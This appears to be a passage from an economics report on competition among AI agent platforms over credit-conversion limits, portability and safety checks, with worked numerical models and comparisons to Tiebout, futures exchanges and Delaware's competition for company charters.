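A deployer has the least control over the part of *S* that comes from those trading partners. It can tell them where it has gone and may offer a discount, but each has its own permissions and records to consider. If they already buy on the new venue, this part of *S* may be close to zero.

### Running copies on several venues

A deployer can try a new venue by copying its agent, leaving the original at work on the old venue while the copy earns ratings on the new one. It therefore avoids most of the trade that a human freelancer would lose by taking working hours away from the old platform. It still pays for extra computing and may have to lock up money in stakes on both sites. It can wait until it knows how much business the new venue brings before deciding whether to close the old account, and it may never have to decide.

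*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that agents can maintain a presence on several networks of any kind at once, so users no longer have to choose between staying and switching. How far this applies depends partly on whether the platforms' systems work together. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) reviews research on interoperability, which makes it easier to switch services and to use several at once. Studies of platform markets have linked lower switching costs with more user turnover and stronger competition, though some researchers dispute that this is always true. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in digital markets, predicts that supply-side outcomes will depend on whether agents operate within platforms or across them.

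A deployer can do better by using both venues than by moving entirely. In the worked example, the deployer valued 80,000 locked credits at $24,000. Suppose it did so because it needs $24,000 of computing time a year and has no other use for credits. It could do 30,000 credits' worth of work on the strict venue, convert 6,000 and spend the other 24,000 on computing. That work is worth about $29,600 after the fee and expected losses. The remaining $70,000 of work is worth $61,740 on the open venue, for a total of about $91,300. That is about $3,100 more than the deployer would get by moving everything.

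This assumes that the deployer can divide its work freely and that a second account costs little to maintain. If both assumptions hold, the strict operator loses 70% of the deployer's business. The next section covers how operators might respond.

### Investment, hold-up and portability

So far *S* has been fixed, but operators influence it through what they let deployers take with them. Xie's model is a five-stage game with an origin platform, a possible destination platform and at least two developers, meaning deployers that also build their agents. The agents start on the origin platform.

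1. The origin commits itself to a level of portability *p*, from 0 to 1, and to a standard of evidence for the records that developers may export.
2. The destination sees these terms and announces what share *q* of an imported record it will recognise.
3. Each developer decides how much to invest in its agent.
4. The origin sees the investment and sets its fees, or changes how it shares revenue or assigns tasks.
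5. Each developer stays, leaves or, where the rules permit, uses both platforms.

The problem arises because the origin sets its terms at stage 4, after the developers have spent their money. In the basic version, it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gives each developer only what it could earn elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up. Developers expect this and invest less at stage 3, which also hurts the origin by leaving it with less capable agents. The origin cannot simply promise fixed terms, since computing costs change and it may need to stop sending work to a faulty agent. Portability gives developers some protection while leaving the origin free to adjust its terms.

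In Xie's illustrative example, a developer can protect a return of 0.8 + 2*pq* per unit of investment. The cost rises with the square of the investment, and the developer's best choice is to invest (0.8 + 2*pq*)/4. It therefore invests 0.2 if it can take no recognised record with it, and 0.7 if it can take everything. The best investment for all parties together is about 0.65.

Bargaining power helps developers, but it solves the problem only if they have all of it. Letting each developer keep everything its own agent earns would not be enough either. A payments agent, for example, may earn little itself but enable booking and purchasing agents to complete their jobs, and its developer has no reason to count those agents' gains.

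Xie considers fees and the assignment of work, not cash-out rules, but an operator could tighten a conversion limit in the same way. In the worked example, if the deployer plans one year ahead and would have to spend $60,000 to leave, moving would be worth $28,200. Staying would still be worth $29,700 even if the strict operator cut openness from 0.2 to zero, so the deployer would stay, though it would probably regret having built so much on that platform. If *S* were $10,000, it would have left before the cut.

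An export right has no value unless another platform honours it. If the origin lets a developer take 80% of its record and the destination recognises half of that, the developer can use 40%. The destination gains from capable newcomers, but it has to pay to check their records and may be harmed if those records are out of date or false. Better evidence makes the destination willing to recognise more, but the origin may not allow more to leave, because recognition also makes departure more attractive and forces the origin to offer developers better terms. If export and recognition each have a fixed setup cost, both platforms may do nothing, because neither gains by acting alone. An agreement to recognise each other's records could solve this problem. Xie assumes that the destination keeps to its announced rule, and shows in an appendix that developers will invest even less if the destination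 can reduce recognition after they have invested.

The origin's most profitable level of portability can be zero, partial or full. The origin gains from the extra investment that portability encourages, but it has to leave developers more of the proceeds and loses some business to its rival. In Xie's baseline, with fairly reliable evidence, the most profitable *p* is 0.42, while the level that is best for all parties combined is about 0.84. The origin allows too little portability in this case because it counts developers' better terms and its rival's new business as losses, although they are mostly transfers between parties.

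The result reverses if portability has large costs that the origin does not bear. Xie mentions duplicated infrastructure, fragmented markets and security problems. When these outweigh the transfers, the origin is too open. In sandbox economies, another such cost would be spillover harm from agents that move to a venue with looser conversion rules. An operator might offer generous export rights to attract investment and thereby make it easier for deployers to escape its own limit.

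The model leaves out price competition among several similar origin platforms, which matters most for a race between operators. It also leaves out new platforms entering the market, customers' choice of platform, and an operator's temptation to favour its own agents. An appendix deals briefly with developers who use several platforms from the start. These developers are less exposed to hold-up, so a formal right to export adds less to their investment, although ratings issued by one platform may still be useless on another. Xie uses numbers to illustrate the algebra and has no data on how real developers or platforms behave. The model gives good reasons to think that *S* depends on operators' choices, but it cannot show whether competition would raise or lower it.

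### Harm that the deployer does not count

The deployer's formula includes its own fraud losses, through *r*, but not the effects on anyone else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the move to the open venue causes $60,000 of spillover harm in a year, through losses on other platforms and in the ordinary economy. The deployer gains $45,036 and pays $10,000 to switch, so it is $35,036 better off. Counting the harm, everyone together is about $25,000 worse off. Some of the deployer's gain may also come at the old operator's expense, if the operator had been keeping the dollars that buyers paid for credits nobody spent.

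If the harm were only $20,000, the same move would leave people better off overall. The deployer would move whether the harm was $20,000 or $60,000, because it does not take the harm into account. With harm of $60,000, it would stay only if it had to bear more than 58% of that harm.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* analyses a similar problem with checking agents' work. A deployer pays the whole cost of its checks, but other deployers benefit from the tools and precedents that the checks produce, and much of the damage from skipping them falls on outsiders. Each deployer checks only until a little more checking would cost it more than it would gain. If it bears only a fraction of the harm, it checks too little, and as that fraction approaches zero it stops checking altogether. Unlike skipping checks, moving to a venue with looser rules directly increases the deployer's income, so the temptation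 may well be stronger.

The paper's remedies include strict liability, under which a deployer pays for damage whether or not it was careless, and compulsory insurance. Unlike a platform's conversion limit, either could still apply after the deployer moves to another venue. But a court or insurer would need to trace the damage to a particular deployer. That may be feasible when an agent defrauds a customer, but it is much harder when no single agent is to blame, as in a market crash to which thousands of agents contribute or the gradual replacement of human workers.

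## How operators respond when deployers can leave

In the last section's worked example, the strict operator lost 70% of a deployer's business to a rival with no conversion limit. It could loosen its own limit, but it has other ways to keep the business. Lower fees would hardly help, because the deployer pays them only on the fifth of its earnings that it converts. Eliminating the 2% fee would save the deployer $396 a year, compared with a gap of about $45,000.

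Letting credits buy more would have a much larger effect. If the deployer could buy everything it needed with credits at face value, the strict venue would be worth $98,604 a year, about $10,000 more than the open one. But a company that sells computing time must pay its own bills in dollars, so the operator would probably have to redeem that company's credits more freely than other deployers' credits. Money would then leave the sandbox through its suppliers.

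The operator could also promise not to worsen its terms. In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, a platform can use such a promise in place of portability, because both protect part of the return on a developer's investment. But a promise never to tighten a conversion limit would be awkward, because an operator most needs to restrict withdrawals during a crash or a wave of fraud.

If these measures are not enough, the operator has to decide how far to loosen.

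### A game between two operators

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two operators, *i* and *j*, each choose an openness between 0 and 1 at the same time. Operator *i* earns

*m*[1/2 + *b*(*oᵢ* − *oⱼ*)] + *g*·*oᵢ* − *λ*(*h*/2)*oᵢ*² − *μ*(*h*/2)*oⱼ*²

Here *oᵢ* is its own openness (*c* in the deployer's formula) and *oⱼ* is its rival's. The other symbols are as follows.

- *m* is the total that customers pay the two operators in a year. Equally open operators split it equally.
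- *b* is how strongly customers follow openness. At 0.2, a fully open operator gets 70% of the market against a rival that allows no conversion.
- *g* is what an operator gains from its own openness, whatever its market share. OKX, for example, might earn trading fees when developers sell their tokens on its exchange.
- *h* is the scale of the harm. A venue with openness *o* causes harm of (*h*/2)*o*², so doubling its openness quadruples the harm.
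- *λ* is the share of this harm that the operator bears itself, through refunds, lawsuits or fines.
- *μ* is the share that its rival bears, for instance when fraud on one platform scares buyers away from both.

Outsiders bear the remaining share, 1 − *λ* − *μ*.

When operator *i* raises its openness slightly, it gains *mb* + *g* per unit of the increase. It also bears extra harm of *λh*·*oᵢ* per unit, which grows as the venue opens. The operator does best where the gain and the extra harm are equal:

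*o* = (*mb* + *g*)/(*λh*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the operator chooses 1.

Suppose the operators act as a cartel and maximise their joint profit. Customers that one venue wins from the other add nothing to the total, so *mb* drops out. Harm to the other venue now counts, so *λ* becomes *λ* + *μ*, and the best openness is *g*/((*λ* + *μ*)*h*).

The social optimum also includes effects on deployers and outsiders. If deployers gain *B* per unit of openness on each venue, and all harm counts wherever it falls, the best openness is (*g* + *B*)/*h*.

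Let *m* = 1, which we can read as $1 million a year, with *b* = 0.2, *g* = 0.1, *B* = 0.2, *h* = 1, *λ* = 0.3 and *μ* = 0.2. Competing operators then choose an openness of 1.0, far above the social optimum of 0.3, while a cartel would choose 0.2, slightly below it.

The table shows one operator's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, when each operator chooses between the cartel's level and full openness.

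| | Rival's openness is 0.2 | Rival's openness is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own openness is 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.254 |
| Own openness is 1 | 0.606 | 0.350 |

An operator that opens fully gains $96,000, whatever its rival does, and costs its rival $256,000. If both open fully, each earns $160,000 less than if both had stayed at 0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Schelling described among hockey players.

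With full openness on both venues, deployers gain $400,000 a year compared with a market that allows no conversion, but operators lose $300,000 and outsiders lose $500,000, for a net loss of $400,000. The cartel's level of 0.2 produces a net gain of $80,000, close to the maximum of $90,000 at the social optimum.

The cartel does well here only because the operators together bear half of the harm. With these values of *g* and *B*, a cartel is too closed if its members together bear more than a third of the harm and too open if they bear less. Operators that can pass nearly all the harm to outsiders would agree on a loose limit that does little for anyone else.

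### When the race slows or reverses

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The social optimum is 0.3 throughout, because it depends only on *g*, *B* and *h*.

| Assumption | Competing operators | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Customers ignore openness (*b* = 0) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Customers slightly prefer strict venues (*b* = −0.05) | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Customers prefer strict venues more strongly (*b* = −0.1) | 0 | 0.20 |
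| Operators bear more of their own harm (*λ* = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Operators bear all of their own harm (*λ* = 1, *μ* = 0) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Operators bear little harm (*λ* = 0.15, *μ* = 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*b* can be negative because an operator's customers include the people and firms that buy from agents, as well as the deployers. Deployers want to convert their earnings, but buyers may worry that a dishonest agent will cheat them and convert the money before they can complain. If enough buyers stay away, an operator loses trade by loosening its limit. The deployer in the last section gained only $936 a year, before switching costs, from moving to an open venue with half the trade, so a somewhat larger loss of trade would have kept it on the strict one.

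*The Agentic Economy* (2025) gives some reasons why buyers might prefer a controlled venue. It suggests that "agentic walled gardens", where a firm restricts which agents can communicate with one another, could filter out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes. An open "web of agents" that anyone can join could encourage competition and innovation but would need new ways to establish trust. A strict conversion limit doesn't provide screening or insurance, so for buyers to prefer strict operators, they would have to see the limit itself as protection, or the operators would have to offer those services too.

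A reversed race can also have a bad outcome. At *b* = −0.1, competition drives openness to zero, and everyone together forgoes the $90,000 gain available at an openness of 0.3. Competition comes closest to the social optimum when customers are almost indifferent to openness.

Raising *λ*, the share of its own harm that an operator pays for, is a more reliable way to slow the race. Doubling it would lead competing operators to choose an openness of 0.5 instead of 1. At *λ* = 1 they would choose exactly 0.3, though this depends on *mb* and *B* both being 0.2. In general, an operator that pays for all the harm it causes can still be too open if customers respond to openness more strongly than its value to deployers justifies, or too closed if they respond too weakly.

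Operators may also bear different shares of the harm from their own venues. If an established company bears 60% and a new site with little to lose bears 30%, the established company chooses an openness of 0.5 and the new site chooses 1. The established company keeps 40% of the market and has no reason to become more open, because its best choice does not depend on its rival's.

That independence is a weakness of the game. Both operators jump directly to their final positions, and neither loosens because the other did, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If operators behaved the same way, the established company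 in the example might loosen after all as its market share fell. However, the experiment concerned a race to develop AI, and its participants were not running platforms with customers and legal obligations.

The game also assumes that a venue's harm depends on how open it is, not on how much trade it handles. But a stricter operator may drive business to a looser rival and increase the harm there, as happened with the two platforms in the first section. Finally, operators in the game choose only once, whereas operators that compete year after year can retaliate against one another.

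### Venues that bear their own harm

The best-known argument for letting people choose among rule-makers comes from Tiebout (1956). *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* argues that people reveal how much they want public goods, such as parks and policing, when they choose where to live. If there are enough towns with different combinations of taxes and services, each household can move to the one that suits it best, much as a shopper chooses among goods with posted prices. The paper was a reply to economists who thought no market could reveal demand for public goods, because everyone would understate their wishes and hope that others would pay.

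This suggests that sandbox operators would specialise. Some deployers might choose a strict venue with wary but loyal customers, while others might choose quick conversion and accept more fraud. Variety would then be a sign that competition was working, and a common limit would make some deployers worse off for no reason. Tiebout similarly argued that lower costs alone do not justify merging local police forces if the merger leaves one community with less protection.

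Whether competition among sandboxes would work this way depends on the fifth of Tiebout's seven assumptions, that no community's services help or harm other communities. As exceptions, he described a town that benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and one that suffers when its neighbour enforces the law badly. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated". In the game, his assumption means that *μ* is zero and outsiders bear nothing, which by definition excludes spillover harm.

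Some of Tiebout's other assumptions fit sandboxes better than towns. A deployer can copy its agent more easily than a household can move, and websites publish their terms. Two assumptions fit less well. The first is that everyone lives on dividends, so where people live does not affect their income, whereas a deployer's earnings depend on its choice of venue. The second is that each town has an ideal size. In one of Tiebout's examples, a town's beach has room for only 13,000 residents, so later arrivals have to settle for another town. A sandbox has no such limit, and more trade usually makes it more attractive, so deployers may gather on one large platform instead of spreading out according to their preferences.

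Not everyone has to be ready to move for competition to work. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which surveyed more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed people who shop around can put pressure on local governments and so benefit everyone else. A minority of deployers could put similar pressure on operators, but if they wanted looser limits and the harm fell on others, the pressure would work against those people's interests. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, the economist James Buchanan disagreed with Tiebout because he saw people's movement between communities as a cause of inefficiency.

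Futures exchanges are a closer comparison than towns. A futures contract commits two traders to trade at a later date, and the exchange requires each to deposit money, called margin, in case they fail to pay. Lower margins attract traders but increase the risk of default, much as greater openness attracts deployers but increases harm. In *Competition among Exchanges*, Santos and Scheinkman (2001) asked whether competition would push margins too low.

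In Santos and Scheinkman's model, an exchange must break even, so it covers defaults by paying less to the traders who win. Those traders therefore care about the margins that everyone else has to post. If exchanges can see how reliable each trader is, competing exchanges set the margins that a planner facing the same constraints would choose. A monopolist requires less margin because its pricing leads traders to take smaller positions, which makes them less tempted to default. In the game above, by contrast, the cartel was stricter than the competitors. The results differ because the cartel takes account of harm that one venue does to another, and their model has no such harm.

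When exchanges can't tell reliable traders from unreliable ones, they can set margins too high or too low. If the legal penalties for default are heavy, unreliable traders want to join the reliable traders' exchange for its better payouts, so that exchange raises its margins above the efficient level to keep them out. If the penalties are light, reliable traders may prefer the unreliable traders' exchange, where lower margins let them take larger positions. The unreliable traders' exchange then has to lower its margins further, and accept more defaults, until reliable traders no longer want to join. In one of Santos and Scheinkman's examples, this reduces its margin from 29% to 26% and the share of promised payments that winners receive from 94% to 90%. A sandbox operator faces the same pressure to lower its standards when it can't tell who runs its agents and cheats face little punishment.

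Both results depend on exchanges bearing the cost of defaults and passing it on to their traders. An exchange is a party to every trade, so a default costs it money directly. But a sandbox operator that pays workers in USDC through an escrow contract may lose nothing if one of its agents takes the money and later turns out to have defrauded people elsewhere.

Santos and Scheinkman also collected evidence on how strongly customers react to stricter terms. A study of more than 500 margin changes in eight metal futures contracts found that a 10% increase in margin reduced trade in a contract by 1.4% and raised trade in similar contracts by 1.8%. This response is modest, but larger increases can reduce trade drastically. When the New York exchange COMEX more than tripled its copper margins in late 1965, at the government's request, daily trade fell from 832 contracts to 260.

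The Osaka and Singapore exchanges competed over futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares. Osaka had more than 90% of the market by the end of 1990. Between January 1990 and August 1993 it raised its margin requirements four times, while Singapore cut its own five times and raised them twice. By December 1993 Singapore required 15% of a contract's value and Osaka required 30%, and Singapore had won back 30% of the trade. One of the firms that moved was the British bank Barings, whose trader Nicholas Leeson ran up the hidden losses that destroyed it. Singapore normally checked large positions, but it accepted the bank's assurance that an opposite position in Osaka balanced its position in Singapore. A deployer with copies of its agent on several platforms could mislead an operator in the same way.

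The head of the French futures exchange blamed Leeson's losses at Barings on competition between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and said that cutting security "increases the risk for everyone involved". Santos and Scheinkman disagreed, because Barings had deposited enough margin to cover the Singapore exchange's costs, and only the bank's own creditors, shareholders and employees lost money. They accepted that public standards might be desirable if central banks have to step in after rare, large shocks, since the exchanges would not then bear all the harm themselves. The Barings case suggests that a venue can loosen its terms considerably without hurting outsiders if its remaining safeguards cover the damage, but an agent platform that holds no deposits lacks that protection.

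### Strict venues as a recommendation

Customers may also choose a strict venue to gain other people's trust. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the owner of an idea chooses a certifier, such as a technical standards body. The certifier may approve the idea, reject it or demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the idea, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt or pay for it.

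Owners with the most attractive ideas choose the certifiers friendliest to them, because users need little persuading. Owners with weaker ideas have to accept a tougher certifier and make more concessions. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found this pattern in practice. Standard-setting organisations that were friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions and attracted better standards. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker when owners had only a few organisations to choose from.

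A strict sandbox could serve as a certifier. A new translation firm might accept tight limits because buyers trust agents registered there, while a well-known firm could choose a looser sandbox and rely on its reputation. The looser sandbox would then have the better agents, so if prominent deployers moved to looser sandboxes, that would not by itself prove that standards were collapsing. A buyer who didn't know the well-known firm might wrongly take its agent's registration in a looser sandbox as a sign of poor quality.

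Whether competition makes venues stricter or laxer depends on whether the people a deployer must persuade are also the people a bad agent would harm. A buyer who risks losing money can insist on a strict venue. But the deployer does not need the approval of a worker whose job an agent takes over, or of someone caught up in a market crash, because they are not the agent's customers. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) showed that a certifier must also care enough about users for its approval to carry weight. An operator that earns its income from deployers may find it hard to demonstrate that it does.

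Deployers can also apply to one certifier after another until one accepts them. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains why certifiers often keep rejections secret. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, and secrecy can increase a certifier's market power by making a lower-ranked rival's approval look worse. If a strict operator does not publish its rejections, buyers on a looser platform cannot tell which agents are there by their deployers' choice and which are there because the strict operator rejected them.

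*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be for buyers to check what competing agent platforms tell them. It models personal agents that collect recommendations from several platforms on a user's behalf. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item suits the user without changing the item. If the agents keep no record of past exaggeration, then once every platform exaggerates as much as possible, none has a reason to exaggerate less. Every item then looks equally good, so the agents choose at random, and users may be worse off than if they had stayed on one platform.

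Zheng and colleagues study a remedy in which each user's agent compares what a platform promised with what the user got, and discounts the platform's later promises accordingly. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) uses a similar record of each platform's reliability. But users learn only about the items they choose, so the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, one new platform offers items worth 1, and 18 others offer items worth nothing. If all 20 claim to be perfect, the user's first ten purchases average at most 0.15 under Zheng and colleagues' formula. In tests based on Amazon data, keeping records helped, but users on average still did worse than on their original platform.

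Buyers who tried to avoid loosely run sandboxes would face the same difficulty. They can read a conversion limit in an operator's terms, but they can't easily see whether the operator enforces it or whether its agents behave better as a result. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, clients of the new agent sites already struggle to identify reliable agents that don't yet have a long work history, because entry is cheap, verification is limited and reputation systems are immature. For *b* to be negative, buyers would have to judge whole platforms as well as individual agents, which is more plausible for large companies that buy often from a few platforms than for people who buy once.

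The models' conclusions depend on different assumptions. The table includes Xie's portability model from the last section, which concerns a different operator decision but raises a similar question about costs.

| Work | What competitors choose | What decides the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tiebout | Taxes and services | Whether one community's choices affect others |
| Santos and Scheinkman | Margins | Whether exchanges bear the cost of defaults and can judge traders |
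| Lerner and Tirole | Toughness of certification | Whether the owner has to persuade the people at risk |
| Zheng and colleagues | Exaggeration | Whether users can check enough past claims |
| *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* | Portability | Whether an operator's losses are transfers or it escapes real costs |

### Safe agents that lose business

Agents inside a single sandbox also compete, and the cost of safety checks can start the race to the bottom that *Distributional AGI Safety* warns of. Tomašev and colleagues attribute this to adverse selection, in which better products disappear from a market because buyers cannot recognise them. If buyers see only price and speed, they choose agents that skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more.

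Whether the higher price covers the cost of the checks depends on who bears the damage when an agent fails. Suppose an unchecked agent charges $100 for a job and causes $15 of damage on average, and that $10 of checks would prevent the damage. If the buyer bears all the damage, it should be willing to pay up to $115 for a certified agent, which needs to charge only $110. If the buyer bears $5 and outsiders bear $10, it will pay no more than $105. The certified agent then loses the sale, even though its checks would prevent $15 of damage for $10. A perfectly accurate certificate would not help, because the buyer already knows the risk and has no reason to pay to protect outsiders.

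The certificate would not be perfectly accurate. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the problem remains hard because people can't always estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. If the unchecked agent's expected damage could be anywhere from $2 to $60, the buyer can't tell whether certification is worth an extra $10, and the certifier can't tell how much checking to require. Certification is likely to work best for routine tasks whose failures have been recorded for a long time, which are probably not the tasks that worry people most. If several certifiers competed, deployers could also look for a lenient one.

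Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for the harm they do to others. A $10 charge on each unchecked job in the example would raise its price to $110, and the certified agent would win the sale. They illustrate the proposal with a fee for adding repetitive material to a database that many agents share, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An operator can calculate this fee from how closely the new material resembles what is already there. It would be much harder to calculate how much a single agent's withdrawals contribute to a financial crash.

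Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, claims to reverse adverse selection by building safety into the platform, so that individual agents no longer bear the burden. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is behind the platform the paper proposes. Other agents would check each agent's work before the platform released it, and agents that broke the rules could lose money they had staked. A cautious agent would be at no disadvantage against a careless one on the same platform, because both would go through the same checks. But the checks would still cost money and delay work. If a rival platform skips them and offers cheaper or faster service, deployers have a reason to move there, and the operator faces the same choice over safety checks that it faced over conversion.

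## Who chooses the rules: competition among US states for company charters

A US company can choose which state's company law it will follow, regardless of where its offices and customers are. It chooses by incorporating in that state, which means registering its charter, or founding document, there. The state's law then governs the company's internal affairs, chiefly the relations between its managers and its shareholders. If a Californian company incorporates in Delaware, its staff stay in California, but Delaware law applies when shareholders sue its directors.

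Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, describes how a listed company can later move its charter to another state. The board recommends the move, and the company usually merges into a subsidiary it has set up in the new state. Holders of a majority of the shares must generally approve. Little else about the business changes, but moves are uncommon. Kahan cites a count of 607 moves by listed companies from 1995 to 2013, about 32 a year.

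Delaware charges its companies an annual franchise tax. This tax and similar fees from partnerships and limited liability companies supplied 26.6% of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Calls for Swift Passage of Senate Bill 21* (2025) put the income at roughly $2.2 billion and more than a third of the budget, but that figure presumably includes other revenue. The governor's office also said that 81% of companies that went public in the US in 2024 had Delaware charters.

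The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that this dependence reassures companies, because a state that needs their money is unlikely to turn its law against them. The dependence also gives Delaware a strong reason to listen when companies threaten to leave.

Although the company pays the tax, managers have much of the say over where it incorporates. Managers who dominate the board can block a move that would help shareholders, just by keeping the board from recommending it. To push through a move that would harm shareholders, they also need to win the shareholder vote.

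### Cary's race to the bottom and Winter's reply

In 1974 the law professor William Cary described competition among states as a race for the bottom. He argued that states want the tax revenue and managers choose where to incorporate, so states write laws that suit managers. He thought Delaware's court decisions had become unfavourable to shareholders as a result.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if managers chose bad laws, investors would pay less for the company's shares, so it would have to pay more to raise money. Eventually it might fail, or another company might buy it cheaply and replace its managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose laws that made the company more valuable, and states would compete to provide them. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) accepts most of this argument and concludes that state laws have tended to match what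 investors want.

Both arguments can be right at different times, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a founder owns an entire company and is about to sell 60% of it on the stock market. Incorporating in a lax state would reduce the company's value by $10 million but bring the founder $5 million in private benefits, such as easier deals with the founder's other businesses. If investors understand the law, they will pay $6 million less for their 60%, and the founder's remaining 40% will be worth $4 million less. The founder would lose $10 million to gain $5 million, and so chooses a stricter state.

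After the sale, moving to the lax state would cost the founder only $4 million and still bring in $5 million. The founder would now like to move, but the other shareholders would lose $6 million and can vote against it. They may be unable to stop it if the founder's shares carry extra votes. Fox reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, an arrangement founders use to keep control.

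Kahan thinks the two camps are closer than they appear. Lucian Bebchuk, a leading critic of state competition, accepts that companies will not choose a law that destroys a great deal of value for a small benefit to managers. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who defend state competition, accept that managers often choose rules that protect them from takeovers but reduce the company's value.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) argued in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* that Delaware's law might have little to do with the results of studies that supporters of competition had cited, in which Delaware companies were worth more than others. Companies do not choose their state at random, they argued, so the difference might come from the kind of company that picks Delaware.

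They added that even a real benefit from Delaware law would not show that competition works well. Suppose every company would be worth 100 without competition. Competition leads all states to favour managers, which costs each company 5, but Delaware's experienced courts add 2. Delaware companies are then worth 97 and the rest 95. A researcher who compares them will find that Delaware companies are worth more, although competition has made every company worse off. Likewise, if agents on the most popular sandbox platform cheated less often than agents elsewhere, that would not show that competition among platforms had reduced cheating.

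### Whether states compete, and with whom

Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete. In 2002 Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that only Delaware does so actively. Most other states charged either a low flat tax or a tax on business done in the state, which companies had to pay wherever they incorporated, so these states would have earned little even if they had attracted a large share of listed companies. They also had not copied the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialised business court. In most states that would have required a constitutional amendment, and lawyers who rely on jury trials would probably have opposed it.

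Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that the other states were not competing, but thought those states had given up because they could not win. Investors and lawyers know Delaware law, and its courts have decided more cases than any rival's, which makes the outcome of a dispute easier to predict. These network benefits grow as more companies use the same law. A rival would struggle to match them, and Delaware could quickly copy any improvement the rival made to its own statutes.

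Romano disagrees with both accounts. She describes other states as competing defensively, revising their laws to keep local companies without trying to overtake Delaware. She also argues that Delaware might behave competitively even if no state were challenging it, because one could start at any time.

Nevada is the clearest case of a state that set out to attract companies. It exempted managers from most liability to shareholders in 2001 and raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003. It came to draw about 6–7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state. Kahan regards this as compatible with his earlier argument that politics had kept states from competing, since a change in politics could bring in new competitors. Texas later began competing as well.

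Mark Roe argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the federal government puts more pressure on Delaware than other states do, because Congress can take over any part of company law from the states. Delaware therefore has to avoid rules that would provoke Congress, even if companies would prefer them. Congress imposed national rules on audit committees and financial controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and gave shareholders a vote on executive pay in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

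Federal rules can also fill gaps that states leave. For more than 80 years, Delaware law did not expressly address when shareholders may put a non-binding proposal in the documents a company sends out before a vote, and a federal rule largely settled the matter. Hunter (2026) reports in *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* that the group of lawyers who draft most changes to Delaware's company law took up the subject in November 2026.

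The effect of a federal threat is hard to measure, because Congress does not need to act if the threat works. But if Roe is right, Delaware's history does not show what happens when venues compete with no authority above them.

### Measuring the value of a Delaware charter

Much of the statistical work starts from Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). Daines compared companies by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets, and found that Delaware companies had a higher Q than similar companies elsewhere. But Bebchuk and colleagues reported that the difference varied in size from year to year and had disappeared in the latest data, which fits Subramanian's finding that it was short-lived.

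Anderson, Brown and Gupta later examined 16 years of data on all companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator. They explain in *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that Delaware companies again appeared to be worth more at first. The result turned negative once the sample included companies incorporated abroad and the analysis controlled for lasting differences in the data. Because the result changes sign with the choice of sample and controls, it is weak support for either side.

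Event studies avoid some of these problems by following a single company's share price when it announces a move. They generally find a rise of about 1%. But shareholders have to approve a move, so these studies provide little evidence about the moves that managers prevented or the choices founders made before going public. Bebchuk and colleagues also point out that companies may schedule such votes when business is going well, and other news may arrive at the same time.

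In *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, Eldar and Magnolfi estimated what companies want from the states they choose. They collected more than 80,000 yearly observations on 8,700 listed companies from 1995 to 2013. Their model treats the laws of each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as a bundle of features. It assumes that after its first choice, a company has only some chance of reconsidering its state in any given year, and they estimated that chance from the data. Without this assumption, the model would treat a company that had not thought about moving as one that was content to stay.

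The average company disliked laws that protect managers from takeovers or lawsuits, and large companies with many shares held by institutions, such as pension funds, disliked them most. Eldar and Magnolfi estimated that Delaware could lose about 11% of its market share and $35 million to $70 million a year in franchise taxes if it adopted stronger protection against takeovers. Nevada's laws appealed mainly to small companies with few institutional shareholders. Eldar and Magnolfi concluded that Nevada put little pressure on Delaware because most of Delaware's revenue comes from large companies.

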